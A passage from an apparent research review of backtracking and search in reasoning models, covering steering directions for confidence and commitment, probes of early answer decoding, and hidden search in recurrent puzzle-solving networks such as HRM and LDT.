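The direction was a poor detector of backtracking. In a sample trace, the residual stream had a positive component along it at many tokens unrelated to backtracking. The model also sometimes backtracked without this component. The researchers suggest that the model combines several such signals. They tested only one reasoning model, so the same may not hold for others.

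### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang and colleagues looked for an internal estimate of whether the model's current approach will succeed, similar to the value function in reinforcement learning. They built their direction from 300 generated conversations, without using any retreats. In each conversation, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part, and Qwen3-8B processed the finished text.

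In the paragraph after the player discovers the rule, the researchers subtracted the average residual stream over the tokens before the dash from the average over the tokens after it. They averaged these differences over conversations and called the result the value axis. On 25 new rules, it separated tokens before and after the deciding token with an AUC above 0.95 in layers 21 and 22. However, the "after" tokens always come later in the paragraph, both in the test and in the data used to construct the axis, so the axis could partly encode position.

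The tests on other material therefore matter more. After each AIME run, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct. The stream's alignment with the axis just before the reply distinguished confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUC above 0.75. Alignment was lower in runs with a backtracking phrase than in other runs at the same distance from the start, and it dropped sharply right before the phrase.

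As expected, steering by adding the axis reduced the share of runs with backtracking and made the model more likely to label its answer correct, and subtracting the axis had the opposite effects. When the researchers asked whether the answer was incorrect, adding the axis made "yes" less likely, so the axis does not simply promote the word "yes".

Results on program code suggest that the axis also responds to something other than expected success. Correct solutions to 225 programming problems scored higher than altered versions, but the difference was largest when the lines were shuffled (1.05 standard deviations) and next largest when single letters replaced variable names (0.69). Real bugs were harder to distinguish from correct code. A program with single-letter names still works, so the axis may partly reflect how ordinary the text looks. The drop before a retreat could then partly reflect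 an awkward passage, whether or not it contains a mistake.

### One answer, proposed again and again

Cheng and colleagues studied three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and found that in most runs the model proposed the same answer repeatedly.

| Model | Runs with one distinct answer | Average proposals in those runs | Average proposals in runs with two answers |
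|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 16.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 11.2 |

The next token was a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" after 52% to 62% of non-final proposals, compared with less than 2% of final ones. Of the four causes of a retreat described earlier, re-checking best fits most of these retreats, because the model goes back and arrives at the same answer.

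On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen 3 32B proposed only one answer in 91% of runs but answered only about 67% correctly, so in roughly a quarter of its runs it repeated a wrong answer without proposing another. These counts leave out everything the model tried and abandoned before it first proposed an answer, so they do not show that reasoning models rarely change their approach.

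To measure confidence, the researchers interrupted the model after each proposal with a sentence asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed a confidence direction as the difference of means between 100 proposals with high ratings and 100 with low ratings. They also computed a commitment direction as the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. They then steered at a single token after each of 500 new proposals. The table shows how much the outcome differed between subtracting and adding each direction at its best layer.

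| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word | Stated confidence, 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | confidence | 0.59 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | commitment | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | confidence | 0.65 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | commitment | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | confidence | 0.74 | 6.1 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | commitment | 0.81 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction changes both outcomes, while the commitment direction mainly changes backtracking. The two are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.03 in the layers compared. They also promote different words under the logit lens. In Olmo, the confidence direction promotes words such as "flawless", and its negative promotes "questionable". The commitment direction promotes the start of the marker that ends the reasoning, and its negative promotes "However" and "But". The commitment direction therefore seems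 to act close to the output, on the choice between stopping and continuing.

Confidence tends to rise during a run, so the confidence direction could have been measuring position. To test this, Cheng and colleagues rebuilt it from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions, which removed 83% of the difference in position but kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. They also built a direction from proposals with a high or low probability of a backtracking word. This direction controlled backtracking better than either confidence direction but had little effect on stated confidence, so the confidence direction does more than encode the next word.

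Replacing a proposal with a confidently worded one changed the probability of a backtracking word by at most about 6%, while steering with the direction lowered it by 48% to 71%.

These single-token effects required very strong steering, with an added vector as long as a typical residual stream vector. Weaker steering over many tokens also worked. In runs continued from a proposal in the middle, adding the confidence direction led to an average of 4.2 fewer later proposals and 1,323 fewer tokens, while subtracting it led to 4.8 more proposals and 2,511 more tokens.

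Steering towards confidence from the start shortened the runs by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. The drop was largest on hard questions, such as those in AIME, where Olmo's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the average drop, so some of the early backtracking that steering prevents is evidently useful.

### Is doubt what makes a model go back?

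The three studies took their directions from very different material: text just before retreats, success in a guessing game, and ratings of confidence. Two of them link the direction to stated confidence and can use it to make retreats more or less common. This is good evidence that an internal state resembling doubt can cause a retreat. Ward and colleagues' direction might represent the same state, but they did not test whether it is linked to stated confidence. A simple test would be to compute all three directions in one model and measure the angles between them.

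It is less clear how often doubt explains ordinary backtracking. Across all proposals, Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between the model's stated confidence in a proposal and whether it stopped at that proposal. Even a perfect relation would have given about 0.59, because most proposals are not final. In runs that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01.

Repetition does not follow difficulty in the way doubt would suggest, either. All three models answer about 95% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correctly, and between 60% and 67% of GPQA Diamond. Yet in runs with a single answer, they proposed it more often on the easy questions:

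| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 8.6 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.0 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 6.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

GPQA is multiple choice, which may account for part of the gap. But the averages on AIME are only slightly higher than on GSM8K for two models and lower for the third, even though AIME questions are much harder and also have numerical answers. A habit of checking several times before stopping, learned in training, would explain this pattern better than doubt about the particular answer.

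Models also stop while in doubt. In some runs, the model finally writes that so much time has passed that it will settle for its current answer. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest that high confidence may be sufficient for stopping but is not necessary.

The results suggest that backtracking has several causes whose effects add up. Low confidence makes a retreat more likely, and a separate tendency to continue or stop, captured by the commitment direction, also affects whether the model retreats. Constraint puzzles would allow a sharper test, because an exact solver can distinguish a retreat from a real dead end and a re-check of correct work. If doubt tracks actual errors, the value along the confidence direction should fall further before retreats from dead ends than before re-checks. If it falls equally before both, the model may be expressing doubt out of habit.

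### How a direction can steer well and detect badly

If retreats have several causes, Ward and colleagues' direction could induce them without predicting them. Suppose a model retreats whenever the sum of three signals, a + b + c, exceeds 5. It retreats at a position where the signals are 1, 4 and 3, and continues at one where they are 3, 1 and 0. A probe that reads only a would wrongly rate a retreat as more likely at the second position, yet adding 5 to a would make the model retreat at both.

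The same point follows from Tanyel and Ayvaz's formula for patching, which calculates a direction's effect by multiplying how strongly the output responds to it by how far the stream moves along it. A researcher who steers the model chooses how far the stream moves, but in an ordinary run the movement may be too small to matter, or other signals may outweigh it.

Label errors widen the gap between steering and detection. Random errors shorten the difference-of-means vector but hardly change its direction, so it still works for steering. A detector is scored on individual positions, so even a perfect one will score poorly when a third of the labels are wrong.

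In Cheng and colleagues' study, steering the distilled model along its confidence direction had a large effect on backtracking. But without steering, the stream's component along this direction did not correlate with whether a proposal was final, while in Olmo and Qwen the correlations were 0.49 and 0.64. In all three models, the component correlated negatively with the probability that the next word would be a backtracking word (−0.46 to −0.68). The distilled model's direction is thus informative about the next word but not about whether the model is about to finish.

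### Which retreats help

Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, examined what "wait" does at different points in a trace. They interrupted traces at many points, asked the model for an answer, and calculated the probability it gave to the correct one. In traces that reached the correct answer, this probability often rose in one sudden jump. They call a "wait" before the largest jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". A recall typically introduces a further check of an answer the model has already reached, like most of the repeated proposals in Cheng and colleagues' data.

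The labels depend only on position. Every trace has a largest increase somewhere, so a "wait" before it counts as a rethink even if it has no effect. The comparison between models is more informative. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but each was only about a quarter as likely to precede a rise of more than 80% in the probability of the correct answer, so it apparently learned to write "wait" better than it learned when to write it.

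DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 26% at the start of a paragraph in traces that led to wrong answers and 15% in traces that led to correct ones. But when Hwang and colleagues prevented the model from using "wait" and four other words associated with wrong answers, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.3%. The model probably writes such words more often when it has trouble with a problem, and they sometimes help. The same kind of suppression slightly raised the accuracy of s1.1-32B, from 70.2% to 71.2%.

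Useful backtracks also differ from useless ones in their timing. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi analysed 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME questions. They grouped backtracks into bursts, where each backtrack starts within 500 words of the previous one. The table gives their results for the 2024 questions, counting only fairly clear backtracks.

| | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
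| Traces with at least one backtrack | 77% to 80% | 98% to 99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,500 words | about 3,500 words |
| Average number of bursts with two or more backtracks | 1.2 | 3.9 to 4.0 |
| Probability of a backtrack per line in the last twentieth of the trace | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Correct traces usually contain a backtrack too, but it comes earlier than in wrong traces, where revisions cluster and continue until the end. This agrees with the steering results, in which suppressing backtracking from the start reduced accuracy more than suppressing it later.

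However, the averages combine questions of very different difficulty, and a hard question could cause both the wrong answer and the late revisions. Comparing correct and wrong traces for the same question would remove this problem. Trace length is also a strong alternative warning sign of a wrong answer. Discarding every trace over 12,000 words raised accuracy among the remaining 2024 traces from 73.2% to 80.6%, without any information about backtracking.

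### Reading the final answer before the model writes it

If a model has already settled on its answer, later backtracking may not affect that answer. Several groups have used probes to look for signs of this. Cheng and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which use probes to read the answer, or predict whether it will be correct, before the reasoning is finished. Such a probe can also be used to stop the model early.

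Just before a model writes a candidate answer, its residual stream must contain whatever is needed to produce that word, whether or not the model will keep the answer. A probe that decodes the answer at that point may therefore be detecting the upcoming word rather than a decision. In the traces that *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines, probes decode the final answer no better than chance sixteen tokens before it first appears in the conclusion, but score 0.857 one token before.

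The study separates the two possibilities by training probes to predict either the next candidate the model will mention or its eventual answer. Both are predicted from the same position, just before the model mentions a candidate in the middle of its reasoning. In two model families, the probes predicted the next candidate far more accurately than the eventual answer. With another model and task, the eventual answer was easier to predict, so a result from one setting may not hold in another.

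This matters for backtracking because the next proposal and the last one are usually the same. In 84% to 89% of Cheng and colleagues' runs, the model proposes only one distinct answer, so a probe that reads the next proposal also predicts the last. Testing whether a probe reads a decision therefore requires runs in which the model changes its answer. At a proposal that the model will later reject, a probe for the decision should already favour another answer, or none, while a probe for the next word will favour the proposal.

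*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* reports a patching experiment that moved internal vectors from a written chain of reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. On average, this produced the answer for 17% of the vectors from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B. Some vectors therefore contain enough information to complete the task, but most do not, at least not in a form that the direct run can use.

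### Written reasoning on Sudoku and other logic puzzles

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and science questions, where researchers cannot list exactly which assumptions and deductions still apply at each step. They could make such a list for Sudoku solutions written in prose. The published work so far consists mainly of error counts and examples, but it suggests that models have particular trouble restoring an earlier position.

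In *FINEREASON* (2025), models received a puzzle state and had to produce the next one. They were supposed to make one move forward if the state still had a solution and return to the previous state if it was a dead end. They were much better at moving forward. At dead ends in Sudoku, the most common error for every model was failing to return to the previous state, sometimes by going back too far or to a state that did not belong to the search. The next most common error for the reasoning models was going back and immediately trying another value. A solver might reasonably do that, so the strict scoring somewhat overstates their difficulty with backtracking.

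A trace by Gemini 2.5 Pro, excerpted in *AdaC-GRPO* (2026), shows how a model can lose track of the board when reasoning in prose. At one point a list of digits contains two 9s, and the model keeps reasoning from it. It later writes that its step 20 was wrong, corrects it locally and runs into new inconsistencies. Eventually it writes that it is starting over. The grid it finally returns has two 2s in column 6, although a check in the trace accepts it.

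The study recommends having a program keep the grid, check each placement, and restore an earlier position when the model backtracks. Phua and colleagues used an outside program in much the same way with their small transformers. But the excerpts alone do not show whether the model's internal board was wrong. A model that reprints the grid from time to time can miscopy a digit that its residual stream held correctly, then read the error back. Probing the residual stream just before and just after a faulty grid would distinguish a copying error from an internal board that was already wrong.

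Letting a model write more or backtrack more does not guarantee that it will solve more puzzles. When Beresnev and colleagues let their small models add prose reasoning to 4×4 Sudoku solutions, the models generally scored lower than without it. On Blocks World, the untrained model backtracked 114 times per problem on average and solved none. After training on failed branches, it backtracked 4.5 times and solved 50%, although only 14% of its backtracks went from an error to exactly the last correct step.

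Large models' scores on such puzzles have risen quickly, and the low figures from 2025 are now out of date. In May 2025, Seely (2025) reported that the best models solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Bench, a collection of Sudoku variants, without help. Later that year, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found in *BeyondBench* that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% accuracy on ten hard tasks that included Sudoku, logic-grid puzzles and Boolean satisfiability.

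*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 kinds. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% with extended reasoning but only 0.3% without it.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each solved none of 200 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026). By October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of the first 50, at about 51,000 tokens and one dollar per puzzle. It reached its output limit on 14. It and two GPT-6 models also returned wrong grids, most of which repeated a digit in a row, column or box. Claude Opus 5.5 solved each of 50 hard Snowflake puzzles, another type in the test, with fewer than 4,000 tokens.

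We cannot tell from a score alone why a model failed. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5, now an older model, solved four of five hard Solo (Sudoku) puzzles but none of the five easy ones, where it used only about 800 tokens each. It had solved all five at the normal level, so a misunderstanding about the format seems more likely than a lack of skill. On nine other puzzle types, it solved none of the hard puzzles. For some of these types, such as Galaxies, it also wrote far less on the hard puzzles than on the easier ones, so it seems more likely to have given up early than to have run out of space while searching.

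To test whether models lose track of the board when they backtrack, researchers need complete traces and, for probing, the models' internal vectors. Openly available models provide both. Researchers could ask the model to state every placement and withdrawal in a fixed wording, so that a program could replay the trace like one with push and pop tokens. An exact solver would then identify the real dead ends, and probes could be trained on positions before the first backtrack and tested on those after it. Researchers could also use the same traces to test whether the projection onto the confidence direction falls when the board becomes unsolvable, or only when the model detects a contradiction.

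## Detecting search that leaves no written steps

A written trace shows where a model backtracks, even when the cause is unclear. But a transformer can compare alternatives without writing anything, either in the layers of a single forward pass or by running the same layers repeatedly on their own output. Such a model returns only an answer. It may have searched, by considering several possibilities and using the rules to eliminate some, or it may have made a quick guess and improved it with further computation. In either case, decoding the model partway through can show a wrong answer early and the right one later.

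Search doesn't have to involve backtracking either. A model that follows every branch at once has no guess to withdraw.

### Climbing a tree one layer at a time

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, an early analysis of search inside a transformer, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the tree's edges, a goal and the root, and the model writes the path from the root to the goal. The training paths contain no wrong turns, so at each fork the model has to work out which child leads to the goal before it writes the next node. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

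The model works upwards from the goal. In the first layer, the attention head copies each edge's parent node into the child's position, and copies the goal into the last position. Each later layer can then look up a node's parent and move up one level. If the tree contains the edges A → B and B → G, and G is the goal, the second layer finds B and the third finds A. Working upwards avoids guessing because every node has only one parent, whereas a model that worked down from the root would have to choose at each fork.

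To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a form of patching that replaces a component's output with its output on a different input for which the hypothesis predicts the same value. Here, the hypothesis implies that the head in layer 4 supplies the node three levels above the goal. Its output should therefore be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. The score is

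(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random),

where L_model is the intact model's loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacement, and L_random is the loss of a model that gives every token the same logit. For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because it tests what the head's output represents and not only whether the model needs it.

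Five edges is also the limit of this method, because the model has six layers and uses the first to collect the edges. For longer paths, it also climbs from several other nodes in parallel, using positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. It then merges the partial chains. For example, if the last position has a chain from the goal up to B and another position has a chain from B up to A, merging them gives a chain from the goal up to A. Patching these extra positions with vectors from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

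The model also has a fallback for long paths. Its last two layers raise the logits of the current node's children that have children of their own, since a long path cannot continue through a leaf. This is an informed guess, so whether the model searches or guesses depends on the distance to the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, and the model may use different positions if the edges are listed in another order.

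### When the leading answer changes

Recurrent-depth models avoid the fixed limit by running the same block of layers many times. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a recurrent-depth model with 3.5 billion parameters. It repeats a block of four layers, and a final set of layers turns the result into logits. It was trained with varying numbers of repetitions, so the final layers can decode the state after any repetition. This makes the decoded states more trustworthy than logit lens readings from an ordinary transformer.

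Cui and Ye ran the model on 260 four-choice questions for 30 iterations each and recorded the probability of every option after each iteration. They count a retreat when one option leads for at least three iterations in a row, another later leads for at least three, and the second is the final answer. For example, when classifying starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then "echinoderm". When the wrong options were plausible, the model retreated in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. Cui and Ye conclude that the model notices and corrects its errors.

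The 34% difference in accuracy is probably relative, which makes it smaller than it sounds. The new answer was correct in 52% of retreats, and it is by definition the final answer, so accuracy in cases with a retreat must be about 52%. Accuracy in the other cases would then be about 39% if the difference is relative, but about 18%, worse than random guessing, if it is in percentage points. Nearly half of the retreats ended in a wrong answer.

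Still, the retreats seem to help. The abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar to the question in 72% of retreats, and the other two wrong options make up the remaining 28%. If these figures cover every retreat, the model never abandoned a correct answer, and the later iterations raised accuracy in these cases from zero to 52%. (Chance for the most similar option would then be 33%, not the 25% that Cui and Ye give.)

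But late convergence could produce the same improvement. Suppose the logit of "fish" is 2 from the start, while the logit of "echinoderm" starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 per iteration. "Fish" leads for the first seven iterations and "echinoderm" leads from the ninth. This meets the definition of a retreat, although the model never tested or rejected "fish" and only took longer to compute the right answer.

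Late convergence also explains why the model settled faster when the wrong options had nothing to do with the question, since the right answer then had no strong rival to overtake. (Cui and Ye write that easier options shortened this phase by 54%. Their measurement is that the harder version took 54% more steps, which makes the easier one about 35% shorter.)

In a much smaller recurrent model, the right answer emerged abruptly. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained this 30-million-parameter model on questions that chain together up to ten made-up facts. The right answer typically first ranked highest after one iteration for a single fact and after four for ten facts. When it did, the gap between the two highest logits usually widened by about 6 to 8 in one iteration, and the answer rarely dropped from first place afterwards.

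Some other token must rank first until the answer does. If the same wrong token ranked first for three iterations, Cui and Ye's rule would record a retreat. The intermediate facts in the chain could never be read through the model's output vocabulary, so these readings show when the answer became available but not how the model found it.

Cui and Ye's questions could help separate the two explanations, because each question comes with both tempting and unrelated wrong options. The comparison should use the logit of the right answer, since its probability also depends on the logits of the other options. If rejecting "fish" makes the model turn to "echinoderm", the logit of "echinoderm" should rise at a different time when "fish" is not an option. If the logit follows the same curve either way, support for the two answers developed independently. Changing the model's internal state directly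 would be a stronger test, but Cui and Ye did not do this.

### Sudoku in a recurrent state

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter network that updates two internal states, called high-level and low-level, in up to 16 rounds called segments. After each segment, it fills in the whole Sudoku grid from the high-level state. It can change any digit each time, so it could in principle guess and backtrack.

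Repetition matters for this task. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that an ordinary transformer solved at most 0.4% of 500 very hard Sudokus, while one of the same size that repeatedly updated a single state solved up to 51.4%. They also trained linear probes on the states of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). The table gives the probes' accuracy, in percent, on the high-level state.

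| What the probe predicts for a cell | First segment | Last segment |
|---|---|---|
| Its current digit | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| Whether the digit is correct | 71.3 | 82.5 |
| Whether the digit is repeated in its row | 74.1 | 88.3 |
| Whether the digit is repeated in its column | 74.1 | 87.8 |
| Whether the digit is repeated in its box | 74.0 | 87.5 |

The last three rows could be evidence of search, since a model that searches would benefit from tracking which cells are in conflict, but the accuracies are hard to interpret because the study does not report how common each label is. HRM fills about 82% of cells correctly, so a probe that always answered "correct" would do about as well as the 82.5% in the second row. The directions for row, column and box conflicts are also nearly parallel, so these probes may all be detecting the same general signal that something is wrong.

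Removing the probe directions from HRM's states had about the same small effect as removing random directions. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM's computation does not depend on these directions. HRM could still use information about conflicts, because its state may store the same fact more than once, as Jiang's bracket and parity models did.

Interventions on the whole state are more informative. Setting the high-level state to zero in the first segment lowered cell accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 26.0 in the last. HRM receives the clues again in every segment, so it can rebuild much of the grid after an early loss. But when the researchers inserted the high-level state from a different puzzle at step 4, accuracy fell by 60.6 points, even though 11 segments remained. The output shifted towards the other puzzle's constraints and overwrote some of the given clues.

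HRM therefore recovers much better from an empty board than from a wrong one. A solver that checked its board against the clues and cleared it after a conflict would have had time to recover from both. The test is harsh, though, because a board from an unrelated puzzle is much further from the solution than a board with a single bad guess.

Solved and failed runs also differ in how much the high-level state changes. In a sample of 200 puzzles, the average size of each update to that state fell from about 3.0 to 0.09 in the 93 solved runs, while the state kept changing in the 107 failed ones. The continued change could mean that the search was unfinished, but an aimless process that never reached a stable grid would look the same.

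Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as gradually refining a solution, whereas Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, describe it as guessing. Ren and Liu found that the average error falls smoothly over the segments, but the error on a single puzzle usually drops quickly at first, stays flat for many segments, and then either falls suddenly to zero or never reaches it. The average can fall smoothly despite these jumps because they happen in different segments for different puzzles. If 16 puzzles were each solved in a different segment, the share solved would rise steadily by one sixteenth per segment.

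Some of Ren and Liu's failed runs settled on a wrong grid instead of wandering. In one example, the wrong grid had few repeated digits, and moving from it to the solution first increased the number of repeats. A process that only reduces repeats would get stuck at such a grid, while a backtracking solver would escape by withdrawing a guess. HRM sometimes escapes too, in a sudden leap after many segments, but neither study identifies what triggers the leap.

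To support the guessing view, Ren and Liu gave HRM several versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled and took a majority vote over its answers. This raised the share of solved puzzles from 55.0% to 73.2%. But voting would also help a solver that searches, as long as its mistakes vary between versions. Stronger evidence for guessing is that HRM could fail on a puzzle with only one empty cell, where there is nothing to search. Adding easier puzzles to the training data removed this weakness.

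### A search loop that changes no answers

A system can also have a search procedure that contributes nothing to its accuracy. The Lattice Deduction Transformer (LDT) keeps a list of candidates for every cell. In each forward pass, the network scores the candidates, and a program deletes those with low scores. If some cells are still open, the program sets one to its highest-scoring digit and runs the network again. After a conflict, the program starts over from the original puzzle. According to *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, this system solved 99.999% of 422,786 very hard Sudokus.

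LDT appears to solve puzzles by deducing, guessing and backtracking. To test how much the guessing matters, Komissarov (2026), in *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, built an extended version with proper backtracking, better rules for choosing the next cell, and a shared list of rejected grids. After training on 6×6 Sudokus with 20 clues, the network filled every empty cell in a single forward pass on all 180 test puzzles, which left no cells for the search to fill.

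On a harder set with 14 clues, the first pass still settled nearly every cell, but sometimes deleted a digit that the solution needed.

| First pass | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept every digit of the solution | 137 | 0 |
| Deleted at least one | 0 | 43 |

The zero in the second row follows from the design, because the program never restores a deleted candidate, and if it starts over, the same first pass deletes the same digit again. The zero in the first row is the real finding, because it means that no puzzle failed through a bad guess, a missed conflict or a lack of time. All six versions of the search solved the same 137 puzzles. Backtracking with the list of rejected grids only saved work, by reducing the number of wrong grids produced from 74,864 to 50.

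Komissarov then tested whether the false deletions depended on how the digits were labelled. The system ran each pass under eight random relabellings of the digits and deleted a candidate only if all eight runs deleted it. With this change, it solved all 180 puzzles without retraining. Repeating the pass eight times without relabelling left all 43 false deletions in place, so the improvement came from the relabelling, not the extra computation.

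The result also held on 9×9 puzzles with 25 clues. When trained on data with relabelled digits, the system solved 96.5% of them, and the first pass settled 94% to 96% of the cells. Every remaining failure again began with a false deletion in that pass.

These puzzles hardly require search, though. An ordinary solver needed a median of zero guesses on the 6×6 puzzles, including the harder set, and three on the 9×9 ones. The LDT's search may matter more on the very hard Sudokus that the original LDT did so well on, but Komissarov did not test those.

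The network can do many steps of computation within a single forward pass, even while the outer search does nothing. Komissarov's network runs its four layers eight times per pass, and the original LDT runs them 16 times. Limiting the original LDT to one repetition lowered its accuracy on the very hard Sudokus from 99.9% to 48%. Komissarov's experiments do not show whether the steps within a pass are a search, a long chain of deductions or something else.

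Search did affect accuracy when the network had to colour a graph of 40 nodes with three colours and no nodes were coloured in advance. The first pass settled only 1.4% of the nodes, and backtracking solved more graphs than starting over, by an average of 2.9 percentage points across three training runs. The first pass settles so few nodes because of symmetry. Swapping any two colours throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring, so every node can take every colour, and no sound deduction can delete a candidate before the first guess unless something breaks the symmetry, as the clues do in a Sudoku.

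Even with backtracking, the system solved at most 36.2% of the sparsest graphs and none of the denser ones, although an ordinary solver typically solves each graph in about a millisecond. So a learned system may especially need search on problems its network hasn't learned well.

### A search that spreads through a graph

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) give more direct evidence of hidden search. They trained five versions of a four-layer transformer to take a list of directed edges, a start node and two candidates, and identify which candidate the start node leads to. The training paths were three to six edges long. One version answers directly, one writes out the path first, and one receives six blank tokens before answering. The other two feed their final vector back in as the next input, which gives them six hidden steps. One of these two, the bottleneck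 model, can use only the six vectors when it answers, not the graph.

On paths of 7 to 12 edges, the two models with hidden steps were the most accurate, and the one that wrote out the path was the least accurate. Part of the reason is that the right candidate tended to have fewer incoming edges, which models could use as a shortcut. Redirecting irrelevant edges to reverse this pattern greatly changed the accuracy of the direct and blank-token models but had much less effect on the models with hidden steps.

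The main test swaps intermediate states between two runs. Cheng and Zhang made pairs of graphs that differ in two edges at a chosen distance from the start, so that the start node leads to a different candidate in each. They ran the model on both graphs, replaced one hidden vector in the first run with the corresponding vector from the second, and recomputed all the later steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) formally defines this kind of intervention, in which the change passes through every later step before the model answers.

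In the bottleneck model, swapping an early vector could flip the answer when the difference was near the start, but a difference further along the path took effect only when the researchers swapped a later vector. This would fit a model that explored the graph outwards from the start. If it had guessed from the whole graph at once, near and distant differences should have taken effect at about the same step. The blank-token model did not show this pattern.

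Cheng and Zhang also found which parts of the bottleneck model do this. They replaced the outputs of components with their averages until only eight of the 20 attention heads and MLPs remained active in the hidden steps. On longer paths, this reduced model matched the full one 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% when the eight components were chosen at random. One head looks up edges that begin at nodes the model has already reached, and an MLP helps add the nodes those edges lead to to the state.

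This search does not backtrack. If the start node leads to both a and b, the model follows both, so neither is a guess that could fail. Six steps are enough for 12 edges, so some steps must advance by more than one edge.

The same approach would be harder to apply to Sudoku. A model checking whether a node is reachable only needs the set of nodes reached so far, whichever branch they came from. Sudoku branches cannot be merged so easily. If two neighbouring cells contain 3 and 5 on one branch, and 5 and 3 on the other, the merged record allows 3 or 5 in both cells, which also permits two 3s. A model that explored Sudoku branches in parallel would have to keep the boards separate, and its vectors have limited space for this.

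### Three tests for hidden search

The experiments on these models suggest three tests that give different results for a refined guess, a parallel search, and a search that makes guesses and withdraws them.

| Test | Refined guess | Parallel search | Guess and withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove later steps | most of the answer is already there | the answer is missing if it lies beyond the depth reached | a wrong guess and its consequences may be in place |
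| Swap an intermediate state | the effect does not follow the order of a search | later steps carry information from deeper in the problem | the model keeps the inserted guess only if it fits the new problem |
| Require more depth | the time needed changes little | the time needed grows with the distance to the goal | the time needed grows with the length of the failed branches |

**Removing steps.** The researcher has to choose the right loop to remove. In LDT, removing the outer search on easy puzzles would change almost nothing, while removing the repetitions inside each pass halves accuracy on hard ones. Stopping early is a valid test only if training has prepared the model to answer at that point, as it has for Huginn and HRM. Otherwise, the model may fail because the state is unfamiliar. A fall in accuracy shows that the model needs the steps, but not that it is searching, since a long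 chain of forced deductions needs them too.

**Swapping states.** The two problems should differ as little as possible. Cheng and Zhang's pairs differ in two edges, so a changed answer can be traced to those edges. Rodrigues and Kang used unrelated donor puzzles, so their swaps show that the state matters but reveal less about how HRM uses it.

**Varying the depth.** Problems should get deeper without getting larger or gaining other clues to the answer. Cheng and Zhang varied the number of hidden steps only from five to seven, and the bottleneck model's accuracy barely changed. They take this as a sign of flexible search, but a model that had finished by the fourth step would give the same result. A more informative test would cut the steps to two or three and check whether the longest paths fail first. Varying depth alone cannot distinguish search from deduction, because Lam-Muir's model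 also reached its answers later when the chain of facts was longer.

A researcher could look for backtracking in HRM by combining the three tests on pairs of Sudokus with nearly the same clues. In both puzzles, simple deductions leave 1 and 5 as the candidates for a certain cell. In one puzzle 5 is correct, and in the other it leads to a contradiction after a known number of forced placements. If HRM guesses and then retracts the guess, its grid in the second puzzle should sometimes contain the 5 and the digits that follow from it, then lose them all at the same time. The digits should disappear later when the contradiction takes more placements to appear. Under late convergence, each of these digits would change whenever its own cell settled.

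The researcher could then take the state from a segment where the 5 is in place and insert it into both puzzles. If HRM checks its guesses against the clues, the 5 should remain in the first puzzle but disappear from the second, along with the digits deduced from it.
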